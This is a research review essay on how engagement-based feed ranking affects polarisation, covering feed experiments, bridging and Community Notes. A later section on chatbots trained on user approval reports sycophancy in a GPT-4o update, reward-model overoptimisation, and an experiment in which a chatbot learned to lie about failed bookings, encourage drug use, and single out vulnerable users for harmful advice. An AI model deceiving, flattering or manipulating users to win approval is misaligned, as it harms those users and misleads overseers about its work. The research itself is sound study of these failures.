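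Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for some users of ShareChat, an Indian social media platform. These users saw fewer toxic posts, largely because those most interested in such posts spent less time on the app, though they also engaged more with the toxic posts they saw. Nyhan and colleagues found similar behaviour on Facebook, where people who got fewer like-minded posts were more likely to respond to each one. Users partly compensate for a change in the feed, so a large change in exposure can produce a smaller change in behaviour. Kalra's experiment is mainly evidence about what people do online, and does not settle whether ranking makes them more hateful.

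#### Why paying people to leave a platform doesn't isolate ranking

In another kind of experiment, researchers pay a random group to stop using a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such experiments on Facebook. In 2018, leaving the platform reduced political polarisation. Before the 2020 election, it reduced self-reported support for Trump, though this result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

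These findings fit the idea that followed accounts matter, because someone who leaves Facebook loses those accounts along with the ranking. But as with Meta's Project Mercury, the findings can't show that ranking was responsible, because the person also loses friends' messages, advertisements and notifications, and gains free time, which they might spend watching television news or seeing their family.

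The 2018 finding also depends on what the researchers counted as polarisation. Their index included how often people had seen news that helped them understand their own party's point of view compared with the other party's. Leaving Facebook can change that measure without changing how anyone feels about either party, and the effect on those feelings was not statistically significant.

### What both groups have in common

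Like a platform's own A/B tests, these experiments miss effects that reach both groups. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar point about randomised trials of society-wide polarisation. Ranking could have such an effect through politicians, publishers and other creators, because they write for both groups. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages will spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of messages. Ranking could then seriously damage public debate even if its effects on individual users were small.

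Suppose 10% of posts on a platform are angry before it introduces ranking. The ranker places angry posts higher, creators notice, and after a few years 20% of what they write is angry. Because the ranker also shows angry posts more often than others, they fill 30% of the average feed. A researcher who now gives some users a chronological feed will see the angry share fall from 30% to 20%, and will estimate the effect of ranking at 10 percentage points. But ranking has raised the share by 20 points since it was introduced, from 10% to 30%. The experiment misses half of that increase because the chronological group still sees what creators learned to write for the ranker.

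The error could also be in the opposite direction. If ranking gives creators a reason to work harder on quality, as it can in some of the models described earlier, users in both groups benefit, so comparing the groups doesn't measure that gain.

Users affect one another as well. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that their friends found through ranking and shared, and may argue about them in person. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) expect that alternative rankers would reduce polarisation more if platforms adopted them, partly because creators would have different incentives.

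#### Evidence about creators

Some of the most direct evidence that ranking changes what gets posted comes from Facebook's leaked memos. They include the Polish party's estimate that its posts became much more negative after Facebook changed the formula in 2018. If that estimate is right, the party's followers would have seen more attacks even in a chronological feed. But neither the party's account nor BuzzFeed's complaint includes a comparison with similar parties or publishers that the formula did not affect.

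Meta's experiments are also a problem for Clementson's argument. Hiding about 70% of posts from untrustworthy sources had no measurable effect on users' attitudes. If seeing so much less of this material makes no difference within months, it is unclear why a gradual increase in its supply should have a large effect.

There are at least two possible answers. The effect might be slow and take years to appear. Creators may also carry their habits beyond the platform, so that a party that learns to attack its opponents on Facebook does the same on television and in parliament. Hiding posts on Facebook would not protect anyone from those attacks. Both answers are plausible, but they make the claim harder to test, because any null result from a short experiment on one platform is compatible with them.

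Computer models can estimate some of the collective effects that experiments miss when they change the feeds of a few thousand people and survey them individually. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. They used it to simulate a chronological feed for every user. In every month they studied, the simulated users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more.

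The simulation also has limits. It measures who retweets whom, and people can retweet a wider range of accounts without becoming less hostile. Its estimates of how divided audiences were correlated only moderately with the real data (0.61). It also treats what politicians and news outlets posted as fixed, so it leaves out the changes in their posts that concern Clementson.

To measure that change, a platform would have to randomise something other than individual users' feeds, such as creators or regions. It could rank the posts of randomly chosen creators by a different formula and see whether those creators began to write differently, but this would miss whatever creators learn by copying one another. Or it could introduce a new formula in some regions before others and compare what people in those regions post and believe. That would capture more of the effect, but with only a few dozen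 regions to compare, the platform would probably detect only a large effect.

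## Experiments that give the ranker a different objective

A chronological feed is one alternative to ranking by engagement. Researchers have also kept feeds ranked but changed what the ranking promotes, mostly without the platform's help.

### Re-ordering a feed inside the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, the web page requests a batch of posts from X's servers. A browser extension can intercept that batch and send the text of the posts to the researchers' own server, which scores and reorders them. The page then displays the posts as if X had chosen that order. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used such an extension on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook and Reddit. Scoring posts takes time, and a slow feed might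 itself change how people behave, so both teams delayed the control group's feed by the same amount.

The extension can re-order only the posts the platform has already sent, about 50 at a time in the Challenge. It left advertisements and pictures without text where they were. It also doesn't work in mobile apps, where most people use social media. And because only a few thousand users have the extension, politicians and publishers have no reason to write differently, so these experiments can't measure the same shared effects that are missed by experiments that switch ranking off.

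Rankers that rely on text may also have less and less of it to score. Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) reports that Meta cited figures in an antitrust case showing that only 17% of time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram goes to posts from friends or followed accounts. Most of the rest goes to recommended videos. Meta had an interest in low figures because it was arguing that it is no longer really a social media company.

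### Moving hostile political posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2024 and published it in *Science* in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them, and about a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met that threshold.

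The experiment lasted ten days, with no changes in the first three. The extension then pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. The researchers took the added posts from other participants' feeds because they had no access to all the posts on X. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study. The table shows how each group differed from its control group. Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100.

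| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in warmth were small and imprecisely estimated, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. But warmth moved in opposite directions in two separate comparisons, as predicted, which is less likely to happen by chance than either result alone. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment. That survey took place the day after the feeds returned to normal, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

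Meta's much larger experiments found no such change, and a lack of participants can't explain why. A two-degree effect is roughly 0.06 standard deviations of the gap in warmth between the parties, and Nyhan and colleagues could have detected an effect of 0.019. A more likely explanation is that Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, whereas showing fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook had cut uncivil posts by only 11%. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people whose feeds had little political content, who would have benefited less.

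They found no significant effect on engagement and expect any real effect to be small. But people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group. A drop of one sixth would matter to a company, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the drop was real.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test, in which the extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They invited researchers to submit rankers and chose three with help from expert judges. They added two more that used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded those two. The analysis covers 9,386 Americans, including a control group of 2,729.

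The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. "Reported experience" combines questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation | Reported experience |
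|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
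| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 reliable outlets, matched to the user's interests | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Across all five rankers, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation. The average gap was about 40 degrees, so it narrowed by less than 4%. About half of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

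The designers of Add News wanted people to know more about current events, but the ranker had no detectable effect on what they knew. It reduced polarisation but made people's reported experiences worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other party may just be depressing, and notes that the team had little chance to test the rankers on users beforehand.

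#### Time spent on each platform

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.2 minutes on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%). The percentages are this large because people spent only a few minutes a day on each site with the extension running. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can be better for society without always being worse for business.

The figure for X is said to cover all five rankers, but it is identical to the figure for the two Perspective rankers alone. The two sets of figures for Facebook and Reddit are also nearly identical. The five separate estimates for X average an increase of only 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. The other three rankers started a month later than the Perspective ones, and the statistical model compares people at the same stage on the same date, so it may have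 had no control users to compare with the people who started later. The rise on X is therefore good evidence about the Perspective rankers, particularly the one that also moved toxic posts down, but doesn't apply to all five.

#### Ten outcomes and many dropouts

Stray and colleagues had registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and only polarisation, reported experience and time on the platforms changed. Support for political violence, empathy with the other party, well-being and knowledge of the news did not. If none of ten independent outcomes had really changed, there would still be a chance of

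1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

that at least one would pass the 5% test. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.5%. The changes in reported experience and in time on X pass this stricter test. The fall in polarisation, with a probability of about 2%, does not, and the 1.5-degree figure taken alone misses even the 5% threshold.

The paper makes no such correction, but there are other reasons to take the fall in polarisation seriously. Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce it, all five estimates show a fall (though they are not independent, because they share a control group), and Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of similar size. The effect is probably real, but it could easily be half as large as reported.

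The study lost many participants, but this is less of a problem than it seems. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, barely half kept it for a week. The rankers could not have caused these early losses, because nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after they signed up. Later losses are more worrying. The final survey received only 3,739 responses, though treated and control users completed the later surveys at almost the same rate. Because the analysis compares people's answers with their own earlier ones, losing strong partisans would not by itself create an effect. But the result would be misleading if the people a ranker made more hostile were the ones who stopped answering.

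### Building the rankers on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders run their own feeds, so researchers can test a ranker there without intercepting anything. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that William Brady led with 2,000 users over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Participants got an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that moved down toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly.

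Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. The third feed reduced toxic posts relative to the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did. That finding is more encouraging than the Challenge's result on experience. But Brady's team wrote the engagement ranker themselves to resemble those of X and Meta, so the third feed wasn't tested against a ranker that a company had spent years tuning.

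### Ranking by agreement between opponents

Bridging-based ranking favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. Only one of the Challenge's five rankers, Diverse Approval, did this directly. It used a language model to predict how an average Republican and an average Democrat would rate each post. The two Perspective rankers scored posts for a considerate tone, which is a sign that opponents might approve of them.

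Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two posts.

| | Left approves | Right approves | Share of all raters | Lower of the two groups | Midpoint of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | **74%** | 10% | 50% |
| Post B | 70% | 65% | 69% | **65%** | **67.5%** |

A simple vote puts post A first, because the left has more raters. Diverse Approval scored each post by the lower of its two predicted ratings, which would put B far ahead. The midpoint of the two ratings also favours B, because it weights both groups equally regardless of size.

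#### Community Notes

In Community Notes, X's programme for adding context to misleading posts, volunteers write notes and rate one another's. A note appears publicly only if enough people with different views find it helpful, an approach called bridging. Twitter started the programme as Birdwatch and at first used majority vote, then switched to bridging in March 2022. Meta has since modelled its own programme on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

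The software doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers a viewpoint for each rater from past ratings and, in simplified form, fits the equation

expected rating = note's general helpfulness + (note's slant × rater's viewpoint)

If left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, post A in the table has a general helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.4, which reproduces its ratings of 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right. Post B has a general helpfulness of 0.675 and almost no slant. Only general helpfulness counts towards publication, so support that a rater's politics would predict doesn't help a note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) also uses general helpfulness to judge AI-written notes.

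This rule makes the programme hard for one side to take over, but it also blocks most notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. Only 10% ever appeared, and 30% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, leaving 7% of all notes visible.

Notes also arrive late. Those rated helpful take a median of 6.2 hours and an average of 21.7 hours to reach that status, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). Notes reduce engagement with a post once they appear, but *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, cites a finding that only 13.5% of helpful notes appear by the time a post has received about half of the attention it will get.

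The review also reports that accurate notes are less likely to succeed on polarising subjects such as national elections, and that the algorithm is very sensitive to raters who mark down notes from the other side. For example, if right-leaning raters marked down post B in the table because of who wrote it, and their approval fell from 65% to 30%, its midpoint would drop to 50% and the algorithm could no longer distinguish it from post A.

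The supply of raters is a newer problem. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, and warned that volunteers may leave if most of their notes never appear. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that submissions grew by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. About the same number of ratings was therefore spread over many more notes (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

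### What platforms have disclosed about other signals

Companies already combine engagement with other signals. YouTube's predicted star ratings are one example, and Stray and colleagues cite a leaked document on Meta's past use of diverse approval to rank comments. The effects on engagement have varied. Users were as active as before when Facebook stopped counting "angry" reactions, but they opened the app less often when the company tested its stronger model for demoting posts that were "bad for the world".

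Such signals might eventually make up for an initial drop in activity if satisfied users stay longer, but a short test can miss this. Suppose a platform loses 2% of its users every month. A new quality signal immediately reduces each user's activity by 1% but lowers the monthly loss to 1.8%. After one month, total activity is 0.8% lower than it would have been without the signal, so the signal would look like a failure in a four-week test. After about five months, total activity becomes higher than it would have been, and it stays higher. In Facebook's year-long test of notifications, a short-term result did later reverse.

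The argument that quality signals improve retention is much stronger than the public evidence for it. Pinterest rewards saving pins because saves predict return visits, but saving is itself a form of engagement. Stray and colleagues estimate that users take about three months to adjust. The Challenge lasted at least that long, but it measured minutes per day, not whether people eventually left. Stray and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of industry experience by Cunningham and colleagues for the point that a ranking change shifts users' answers about recent experiences more readily than their answers about attitudes. A company that surveys only attitudes might therefore conclude too soon that a change did nothing.

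### Whether people will game the new target

Creators didn't know about the proxies tested in the Challenge and by Piccardi and colleagues, so nobody had a reason to game them. If X ranked posts by compassion and curiosity, political consultants would learn to write posts that sound compassionate and curious, and a language model could do it for them in seconds. The classifiers also make mistakes without any gaming. Stray and colleagues dropped one meant to detect nuance after finding that it mostly responded to comment length, so people would have learned to write longer comments on a platform that kept it.

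The important difference between ranking formulas is what people have to do to raise their scores. A political party could raise its score under Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula by provoking arguments. A bridging formula that counts real ratings would require the party to write something its opponents approve of, which is roughly what the designers want. Fake accounts could pose as opponents, but they would first need a convincing history of ratings. A formula that only predicts approval from the text lacks this protection.

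Community Notes is the best test so far, since its participants have known the rule for years. X publicly announced the switch to bridging and told raters about it with a banner. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri studied contributors' ratings around the change and concluded that it made moderation less polarised. This suggests that people can adapt to a bridging rule as its designers hoped, though a volunteer rating notes has less at stake than a politician seeking votes.

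Even a proxy that nobody games can leave something out. An accurate report of one party's misconduct may never win that party's approval, so a feed that ranked posts only by bridging would tend to bury it. Bridging can also mislead people about one another. In simulated feeds, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement ranking made people overestimate how normal it was to post moralised, emotional political content, while a bridging algorithm made them underestimate how normal some of it was. A better proxy can do less damage than engagement, but whoever uses it has to keep checking it against things it doesn't measure.

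### Who should choose the objective

In the Challenge, academics chose the objective. In the recruitment survey, the researchers told people that they wanted to make "a better user experience" and would make small changes to their feeds. They did not mention trying to change how participants felt about the two parties. Withholding the aim is normal in an experiment, because participants who know it may adjust their answers, but it would be hard to defend as a platform's permanent policy. Stray and colleagues themselves say that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions.

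Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern University that the team was concerned about censorship and so did not remove any posts. Users could still scroll down to the posts, but exposure fell by 91%, so for most readers the result was close to removal. Whoever picks the eight attitudes that count as hostile therefore has considerable power over what people see.

Letting users choose, for example by setting their feeds to their own values, avoids some of this, but many people find it hard to say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal Bluesky feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about choices they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed of light humour. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% the one built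 from their own description. Written instructions without an interview made no significant difference.

Most users will probably pick a feed that someone else has made, which gives its operator much of the power that the platform had. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) compared how 1,366 public Bluesky feeds ranked posts with identical text that different authors had published at about the same time. In a third of the sets of matching posts, a feed's top 50 included one copy but not another. Authors new to a feed lost 74% of direct comparisons even when they had more followers than their rival. A choice of feeds gives readers more freedom but doesn't guarantee that each feed treats authors fairly.

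Users also choose only for themselves, so someone who enjoys attacks on the other party can pick a feed full of them and share some with friends who chose differently. Members of the Challenge team are now building open-source software that would let Bluesky users choose or create prosocial feeds. If enough people use it, researchers could survey each feed's users about things its ranker doesn't measure and publish the results, so that people know what they are choosing.

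## The same problem in chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbots such as ChatGPT write replies instead of ranking other people's posts, but their developers also train them partly on user approval. If chatbots fail in the same way, the cause is unlikely to be something specific to social media, such as viral posts or advertising.

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. Its developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies and then usually train it on human ratings, in which people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Because people can't rate every reply, the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The chatbot then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score has the same role as predicted engagement in a feed.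 Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can write whatever scores highest.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a chatbot's score rises. Asking people to judge quality at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a chatbot's replies against a small model and checked the results with the gold one.

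The simplest way to optimise is to have the chatbot write n replies and let the small model pick its favourite. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from what the chatbot would normally write, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

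| Replies to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small model's own score keeps rising all the way down the table. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much the same curve for methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

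Ordinary noise in the scores would slow the rise in quality but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn from typical replies that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after replies have become far too long. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem.

However, the gain grows slowly as labels are added. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model, that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the gain by about 41%. Raising it by another 41% would take a trillion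 comparisons. Their measurements fitted this relationship well, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

In both experiments the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the only possible failure is learning them badly. That is probably a minor problem for a big platform, which has billions of clicks to learn from. Its larger problem is that clicks don't reliably measure value, and collecting more of them won't fix that. Likewise, if users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training a chatbot on more of their ratings will only make it better at flattering them.

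### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It started withdrawing the update four days later because the model flattered people. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

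OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. As in a feed, changing the weights can change which item scores highest, so a flattering reply that used to score below a candid one could now score above it.

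OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and so did its A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off. The release checks included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed the model in written guidelines to avoid it and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Managers gave the good test results more weight than a few experts' impressions.

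The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured whether users liked the replies, and the new signal had trained the model to produce replies that users liked. Facebook's tests of "meaningful social interactions" had the same weakness.

OpenAI later called the release a mistake. It added sycophancy tests to its release checks and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results were good. It had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, the goal that YouTube sets out in its guidance to creators.

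The company's explanation is plausible but publicly untested, since the company has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs signal. The harm is also hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. A collection of cases also can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

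### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already run a controlled experiment on training a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings several times.

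In one task, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot told them about it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of travelling. In another task, users who were tempted by drugs or violence gave good ratings for encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

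Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Training would favour this because it wins the most approval. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of harmful encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, but one that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it approves of gets 100. The harmful advice would barely change the result of a test that averages over all users.

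Attempts to fix the chatbot worked poorly. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from making them. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

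The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward it. They argue that even a small minority would be enough to cause the problem.

### What real users reward

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 chatbot models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the forum had judged against the poster in every case.

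In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the flattery caused these differences, but the study measured only what people intended to do about the conflict.

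This is discouraging for the popular idea of fixing feeds by asking users to rate what they see. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets and exposed a fault that engagement had hidden. Cheng and colleagues also asked people directly, but those people favoured the flattery. Ratings can correct for misleading clicks when users notice what is wrong with an item, but people who enjoy being told they are right may not see anything wrong.

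The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could give users false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

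Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, which Claude's developers might have hoped would prevent this. It sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

The thumbs-up result is only a correlation. The harmful conversations are mostly personal, and people may rate conversations about their relationships more highly than conversations about spreadsheets, whatever the chatbot says. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may want to defer to someone else. Still, Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the content of the replies explains part of the correlation.

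### Would work on recommenders help to align AI?

Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argued that people worried about future AI should work on recommenders now. Their larger concern was how to make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) act on human values. They said both kinds of system must learn from scarce or poor human feedback, understand goals that people state in ordinary language, and withstand manipulation. Intelligence agencies and companies seeking a higher rank already attack feeds and search engines with more resources than any in-house test team has. Because recommenders have so many users, researchers would also learn quickly which ideas worked.

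Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the AGI problem. They could also imagine the answer being 0.1% or 90%, so the guess is not very informative.

A commenter named Rohin wasn't convinced that recommenders cause a major problem, or that they don't. The post's evidence of harm included two news articles and a paper about phones, which may have nothing to do with ranking. Rohin argued that changing such a widely used system without a specific fault to fix could easily make things worse, and that anyone whose real aim was to align AGI should work on that directly. Rohin also thought the two problems were fundamentally different, because AGI would act deliberately and plan for situations it had never encountered, and recommenders don't.

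One of the authors accepted that the evidence of specific harms was weak, and the post has carried a note to that effect since October 2021. But the author argued that some changes, such as ranking by what users endorse on reflection, would be good even if feeds did no particular damage. The author also replied that a growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could carry out complex new sequences of actions. Rohin asked how anyone knew this, since most such systems seemed to repeat whatever had worked before. Nobody has since published a test showing a deployed recommender doing what the author described, so Rohin had the stronger argument.

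Rohin's other replies partly support the paper's argument. One describes a hypothetical company that trains a reward model on a few thousand carefully considered judgements, then finds that the model gives high scores to terrible recommendations unlike anything in its training data. Gao and colleagues later measured this kind of failure in language models. The failure is a reason to doubt that the proposed repair would be easy, but it is also a technical problem that recommenders and chatbots share.

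It is less clear whether solutions carry over from recommendation systems to chatbots. Facebook's trouble with its engagement measure had been public since 2021, and OpenAI had hired many people from large technology companies. Yet in 2025 OpenAI gave favourable user metrics more weight than its own experts' doubts.

### A bad measure or a company's incentives

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three sources of misalignment: a system's objective may not match the intended goal, people may be unable to see what the system is doing, and the system may serve some people's interests at the expense of others'. Fixing one doesn't guarantee that the others improve.

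A bad objective is enough to cause the failure. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to lie even though no company stood to profit. OpenAI's HH also seems to have resulted from a mistake about the objective, since the company withdrew it within days.

Incentives do more to explain what a company does once it knows its chatbot is sycophantic. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in science, maths and coding. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by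 the end of the year. Daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had done best. But OpenAI says return visits are a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and none of this shows that the company meant to bring the flattery back.

A Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's post argued that a company that relies on subscriptions is aligned with its customers as long as they spend their money on what they want. But OpenAI released HH even though it also wants people to pay for ChatGPT.

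### Whether the system plans

Training that rewards one pleasing reply at a time is enough to produce flattery, so the GPT-4o episode did not require a system that plans. Similarly, a ranker that predicts only the next click can fill a feed with clickbait. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no more harm than with one or two. They don't find this reassuring, because the longer training was unstable and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

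One of their tasks came closer to Russell's claim that recommenders gain by changing their users. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to play down the risks so that more of them would try it. Influencing what users did raised its ratings, but only because the researchers had written users who responded that way, as in the simulated feeds.

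Some of the chatbots wrote out their reasoning before replying, and this reasoning often included a willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for the users' own good. Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The chatbot evidence therefore has limited relevance to Rohin's objection. It shows that poor measures cause trouble in a second kind of system, but provides little evidence about systems that make long plans of their own.

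### Whether people can still correct it

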